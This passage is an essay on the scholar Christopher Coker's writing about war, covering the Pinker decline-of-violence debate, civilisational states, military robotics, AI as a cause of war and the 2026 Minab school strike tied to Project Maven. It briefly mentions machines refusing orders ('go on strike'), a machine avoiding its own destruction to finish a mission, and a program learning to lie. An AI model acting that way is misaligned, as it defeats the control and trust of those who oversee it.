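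A count of wars cannot refute a claim about death rates. Twenty wars that each kill 1,000 people in a world of 8 billion produce a rate of 0.25 deaths per 100,000. A single war that killed 500,000 people in 1950, when the world population was 2.5 billion, would have produced a rate of 20. The first case has twenty times as many wars but a death rate about eighty times lower. Coker counted wars mostly in the years when Pinker found the lowest death rates, so both could be right.

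The invasion of Ukraine is better evidence for Coker, but it is not decisive. Researchers at Uppsala University counted about 200,000 deaths in wars involving states in 2022, chiefly in Ethiopia and Ukraine. That is roughly 2.5 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, well above Pinker's lowest figure but about a ninth of his figure for the Korean War.

Coker could have made a stronger argument. Very large wars are rare, so a few decades without one are weak evidence about whether another is coming. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace among great powers since 1945 would have to last at least another century before anyone could distinguish it statistically from chance. In his 2011 review, Coker had repeated Robert McNamara's estimate that about 160 million people died violent political deaths in the twentieth century, and noted that American nuclear planners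 once expected twice as many deaths in the first week of a nuclear war. Deaths on that scale would wipe out Pinker's trend, but Coker did not use these numbers in 2023.

Coker and Pinker also agreed about more than Coker's tone suggests. In 2018 Coker cited Pinker in support of Hobbes. According to Swanson, Coker set out Pinker's case for a violent prehistory in *Why War?*, followed by some of the evidence against it, then told readers that a non-expert must "go with his gut". Pinker's account of a long decline in violence starts from that violent prehistory, so a reader who accepts both that prehistory and the modern figures has accepted most of the decline.

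### The West, China and the civilisational states

Coker's books on world politics apply the same ideas to whole societies. In *Twilight of the West* (1998) he argued that the Atlantic alliance had depended on a shared idea of the West as well as a shared enemy, and that Europeans and Americans were losing that idea. Their quarrel over Iraq five years later seemed to prove him right. Yet NATO grew from 16 members when the book appeared to 32 by 2024. Fear of Russia has apparently held the alliance together well enough without much agreement on what the West is.

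In *The Improbable War*, which bibliographies date to 2014 or 2015, Coker considered war between China and the United States unlikely. But he warned that people had also thought a great war unlikely before 1914, and that they tend to overestimate how rational leaders are, so complacency was itself a danger. Nuclear weapons weaken the comparison, because the governments of 1914 could imagine winning with bearable losses, and no sane leader in Washington or Beijing can be confident of that.

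*The Rise of the Civilizational State* (2019) is about how China and Russia justify themselves. Coker argued that their leaders now claimed to speak for a whole civilisation with its own values, rather than offering the world a rival ideology such as communism. This let them promote nationalism at home and reject liberal principles abroad as merely Western. He expected such states to clash with the institutions of the liberal order.

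He was especially good on Russia. In an article for Engelsberg Ideas two years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he compared some Russian nationalists to Oswald Spengler, the German writer who believed that civilisations age and die like living things. He wrote that the gloomier nationalists felt winter setting in and dreamed of "one heroic last act". He had noticed bumper stickers in Moscow that read "To Berlin!" and "We can do it again!"

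Civilisation is a poor guide to who will fight whom. Vladimir Putin sent his army against Ukraine even though he insists that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Coker could have answered that the doctrine matters because it gives Russians a story worth dying for. But the Kremlin has also had to offer recruits very large signing bonuses, which suggests that the story alone did not persuade many of them to enlist.

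## Machines, artificial intelligence and human agency in war

A government that cannot find enough willing soldiers may try to use machines so that it needs fewer of them. Coker wrote about this prospect for more than twenty years. He seldom doubted that the machines would eventually work, and worried mainly about what would become of the people who fought alongside them.

### From *Waging War Without Warriors?* to *Future War*

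In *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002), Coker denied that robots and smart bombs make war humane. He explained why most plainly in an article, *The Coming of ‘Killer Robots’* (2013). Enthusiasts for robots wanted to remove courage, fear, cruelty and remorse from fighting, but Coker thought that only people's feelings and values had ever made war humane. A soldier may spare a wounded enemy out of pity, which a bomb cannot do. However, a bomb also cannot act out of cruelty, which Coker himself listed among the things enthusiasts wanted to remove.

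Coker's *Warrior Geeks* (2013) deals with three changes. Armies were connecting soldiers to networks that would let commanders read and mould their thoughts and emotions, preparing to send robots into battle beside them, and looking into drugs that might re-engineer soldiers. An American general had already called one of his soldiers an "F-15 with legs", and Hurst Publishers' *‘F15s with Legs’*, an article on the book's themes, took its title from the phrase. Drone pilots were the most closely connected to the network. According to Coker, the military monitored their brain rhythms, heart rates and eye movements, and could take the controls away from a pilot who seemed too stressed.

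Antoine Bousquet, who later contributed to *Coker on War*, explained the pun in the book's title in a review for Global Policy. The geeks want to make war a purely practical instrument, while the Greeks stand for an older tradition in which it matters what fighting means to those who do it. Coker hoped to reconcile the two and drew heavily on the geeks' science, but he feared that a soldier inside a network would become one more component of it, with no room for comradeship or respect for an enemy.

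Coker also insisted that humanity has no fixed essence and that people are always becoming human. That makes his warning harder to state, because a soldier with a brain implant might simply be the next stage. His best answer is probably his remark that the future is a choice and not a destiny, since on that view soldiers risk losing their part in making that choice.

Steve Redhead (2013), reviewing *Warrior Geeks* for Times Higher Education, found its range of sources breathtaking but thought Coker accepted too many contradictory views of how technology relates to power. In *The Drone Delusion*, Adrian Weale, an army officer for 27 years, raised the more basic objection that a veteran of the Second World War would recognise most of the equipment soldiers use today. Helmets are now plastic instead of steel, but guns, tanks and missiles do the same jobs. He called armed drones little more than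 a curiosity and said that officers now emailed their orders but planned operations much as they had for decades.

Coker had partly conceded the point. In his 2013 article he called progress in robotics "painfully slow" and doubted American military studies that had promised walking robots by 2020. He still bet that robots would be sharing their thoughts with people within 30 years. Weale's remark about drones now looks wrong, since both armies in Ukraine depend on them.

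*Future War* (2015) covers robots, but also fighting in cyberspace, in low Earth orbit and in the crowded cities of poor countries. Coker did not expect any of this to make this century less bloody than the last.

### Waltz's images and Latour's hammer

Coker presented these ideas to theorists of international relations in the second half of the 2018 article based on his Waltz lecture. Waltz called his three kinds of cause "images" because each is a picture of where to look for the origins of war. For the First World War, they would be human aggression, the way Germany was governed, and a system of states with no authority above it.

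Coker thought Waltz's first image, human nature, had gone out of date. When Waltz published *Man, the State and War* in 1959, people assumed that only humans could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. Coker also complained that Waltz believed to the end of his life that people's fate depends much more on their relations with each other than on their relations with their technology.

Coker drew on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who called anything that makes a difference to what happens an actor, even if it intends nothing. A hammer counts as an actor because someone with a hammer can do things that someone without one cannot. Coker agreed that tools make this kind of difference, but he did not treat them as the equals of their users. He wrote that machines enhance human agency without being agents in the way that people are.

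Coker's best example is the horse. The German army mobilised 1.8 million horses in the First World War and 2.7 million in the Second. Horses naturally run from danger, but riders learned to turn that instinct into a charge. Horses gave armies speed and reach without having any stake in the outcome.

Coker thought technology could also give agency back to people who had lost it. He cited research suggesting that women could hunt as well as men with spear-throwers, but not with bows, which demand more upper-body strength. The bow therefore helped make war a male activity, and modern weapons have removed that obstacle. American women won the right to serve in combat in 2016.

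Some of his other evidence is weaker. In the article, Coker wrote that a Pentagon office wanted war to become "Call of Duty for real", a reference to the video game. In *The future of war*, a *Spectator* article also from 2018, he attributed almost the same words to a British suicide bomber in Iraq. Both may have used them, but that seems unlikely.

### Artificial intelligence as a fourth image

Coker then asked whether AI should count as a fourth image, that is, a cause of war in its own right alongside human nature, states and the state system.

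Coker began by playing down artificial intelligence, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension. A modern lift can plan its route to save time and energy, and adjust its speed to keep passengers comfortable, without understanding any of it. Coker thought AI was more impressive than a lift but also lacked understanding.

In 2018 Coker thought that machines able to think for themselves were "a long way off". AI has become far more capable since then, and that view now looks too cautious. It is also harder to be sure that a system comprehends nothing when it can explain its reasoning. But Coker's case rests mainly on machines having no motives of their own and no consciousness, which may still be true of very capable ones.

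Coker never quite answered his own question about the fourth image. In a charming but barely supported idea borrowed from the physicist Paul Davies, he imagined that truly superior machines would lose interest in human quarrels and spend their time proving theorems in deep space. Killer robots might "simply go on strike", and then there would be no fourth image.

AI could also cause a war in a more mundane way, without anyone intending it. In May 2010, automated trading programs helped to wipe almost a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, although nobody had decided to sell on that scale. Shares regained most of their value the same day. Two automated defence systems reacting to each other could start a battle in a similar way, but the deaths could not be reversed.

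The article ends with the prospect Coker called the most depressing, that machines will copy people. They would see that humans make war, conclude that this is what humans do, and help them do it more effectively. He had read about a Facebook program that learned to lie by watching its users. His guess was shrewd for 2017, when he gave the lecture. Companies now train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, a great deal of it about war.

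### Actors, not agents

*War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, a short note from the Torino World Affairs Institute (T.wai), makes the fullest case for denying agency to machines. The online version names no author, but Coker very probably wrote it. One passage, on revenge attacks, poorly trained troops and the pleasure of killing, is very close to his 2018 article.

The note's examples of autonomy include the Harpy, an Israeli drone that loiters until it finds a radar, then attacks it without needing human permission. The author nevertheless argues that the most sophisticated machines will remain "actors, not agents" for some time. An actor makes things happen, while an agent also has purposes and can answer for what it does.

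The first argument is that machines have no motives. Natural selection gave people drives that help them survive and reproduce, but a machine does not care whether it survives. People therefore feel no need to work out what a machine believes or wants, as they constantly do with each other. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine ordered to complete a mission has a reason to avoid destruction until it has finished, even if it has no desire to live. Many people who talk to chatbots also now speculate about their intentions all the time.

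The argument about purpose is stronger. A soldier can ask what he is doing on a battlefield and whether the cause is worth dying for, whereas a machine given a target by its programmers is still some way from having a cause. According to the note, people most want to be useful rather than merely used, and young jihadists will surrender their individuality to be useful.

The author also distinguishes logic from rationality. A logical machine would make the same decision every time, while a rational person has to balance conflicting goods, such as winning and treating prisoners properly, and may refuse to do something that conscience forbids. This is why soldiers, unlike robots, have moral responsibility. Today's language models don't fit the description of a logical machine well, since they can answer the same question differently on two occasions and can set out the arguments on both sides.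 However, trying and punishing one for its decisions would serve no useful purpose.

Coker reached a similar conclusion under his own name in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (2019), arguing that war would remain a human activity until machines became self-aware. In *Will War still need us?*, a University of Oxford interview from the same year, he explained why people would probably keep control of future wars even as machines made more decisions.

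Toni Erskine, a theorist of international relations, agrees that no existing machine is a moral agent but uses a different test for moral agency. She argues that it makes sense to blame states for a war of aggression, even though they feel nothing, because they can deliberate, review their own conduct and act on what they conclude. A machine would have to be able to question and revise its programmers' instructions and act for its own reasons, but it would not need feelings or consciousness either.

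According to Bousquet, Coker held in *Warrior Geeks* that moral agency requires a body and a capacity for emotion, empathy and imagination. Erskine's test, which a machine might one day pass, is better for a student of war, because under Coker's, neither states nor robots could be held morally responsible.

### The case for and against killer robots

Coker could see the attraction of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human instruction. In the *Spectator*, he reported the hope that such robots would feel no fear, hold no racial prejudice and never fly into a rage over the death of a friend, and that it would be safe to surrender to them. Some Iraqi soldiers had surrendered to an unarmed robot vehicle at the end of the 1991 Gulf War.

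Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to preserve "meaningful human control" over killing. Coker answered that humans in control have often behaved abominably. They take revenge for heavy losses, give unclear orders and see their enemies as less than human. He quoted the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has tried to design a conscience for military robots and regards humans as the weakest point in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing.

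Coker wrote in the *Spectator* that a robot's conscience depends on who programs it, "you or the Russians". A machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous, as long as someone has given it authority over life and death. He thought the real danger might lie in handing over more and more key decisions to machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves".

These views are compatible because a machine may be better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at detecting whether a man is holding a rifle, but much worse at recognizing that he is at a wedding.

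### The 2023 writings and Kenneth Payne's objection

In the last year of his life, Coker advised against overestimating the pace of technological change. In *Thinking about the future of war*, a chapter on AI, he concluded that AI would once again change the character of war but would take many years to change its nature. He wanted forecasters to use words such as "revolutionary" carefully and to consult historians and science fiction as well as engineers.

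His last essay is more interesting on how weapons change the people who use them. Coker recalled that Western powers in the late nineteenth century saw the machine gun as a triumph of industrial efficiency. The gun changed their idea of reason, since they expected it to make people without one "see reason" and considered those who still resisted unreasonable.

Coker thought computers might do the same. Some experts had feared that drone pilots would lose their moral skills and come to see war as a game. "This hasn't happened", he wrote, without giving evidence. He was more concerned that people were making themselves easier for machines to read and would end up adapting to them. The real danger, in his view, was "that we begin to think like them".

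Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy and psychology at King's College London, expected AI to alter something fundamental before long. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI because they left the psychological essence of strategy unchanged. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy and Khrushchev were still two frightened men trying to guess each other's intentions. If one of them had relied on a machine to judge the other's intentions, part of that contest would no longer have been human.

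This is awkward for Coker because, on his own view of war's nature, a machine could change that nature without being conscious if it took over enough decisions. He does not seem to have replied to Payne. He could have said that people would still choose whether to fight and what for, which is a good answer as long as people still make those choices.

### Project Maven and the school at Minab

In 2018, Coker called AI "the real game-changer" and gave as his example Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started the year before. He described it as a way of analysing insurgent attacks. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Officers can now use the resulting software to plan a strike in minutes, where it once took hours or days, so it has changed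 the staff work that Weale thought stable. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. An American strike that day hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

People familiar with the strike disagree about how far the software was to blame. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from old information. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says a Pentagon review reportedly listed reliance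 on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Accounts also differ on Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not create targets directly. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

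Coker's warning about handing decisions to machines less intelligent than people fits Minab fairly well, although a person may have made the final decision and missed the mistake. Minab gives less support to the case for robots, which he reported but suspected was wishful thinking. Robots were supposed to be immune to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of seeing what one expects to see. The phrase is best known from the inquiry into the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew misread their instruments in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. At Minab the false expectation was already in the database, and software without prejudices could pass it on quickly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made earlier strikes in Somalia less harmful to civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale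 of strikes with victory, which is close to what Coker meant by people thinking like computers.
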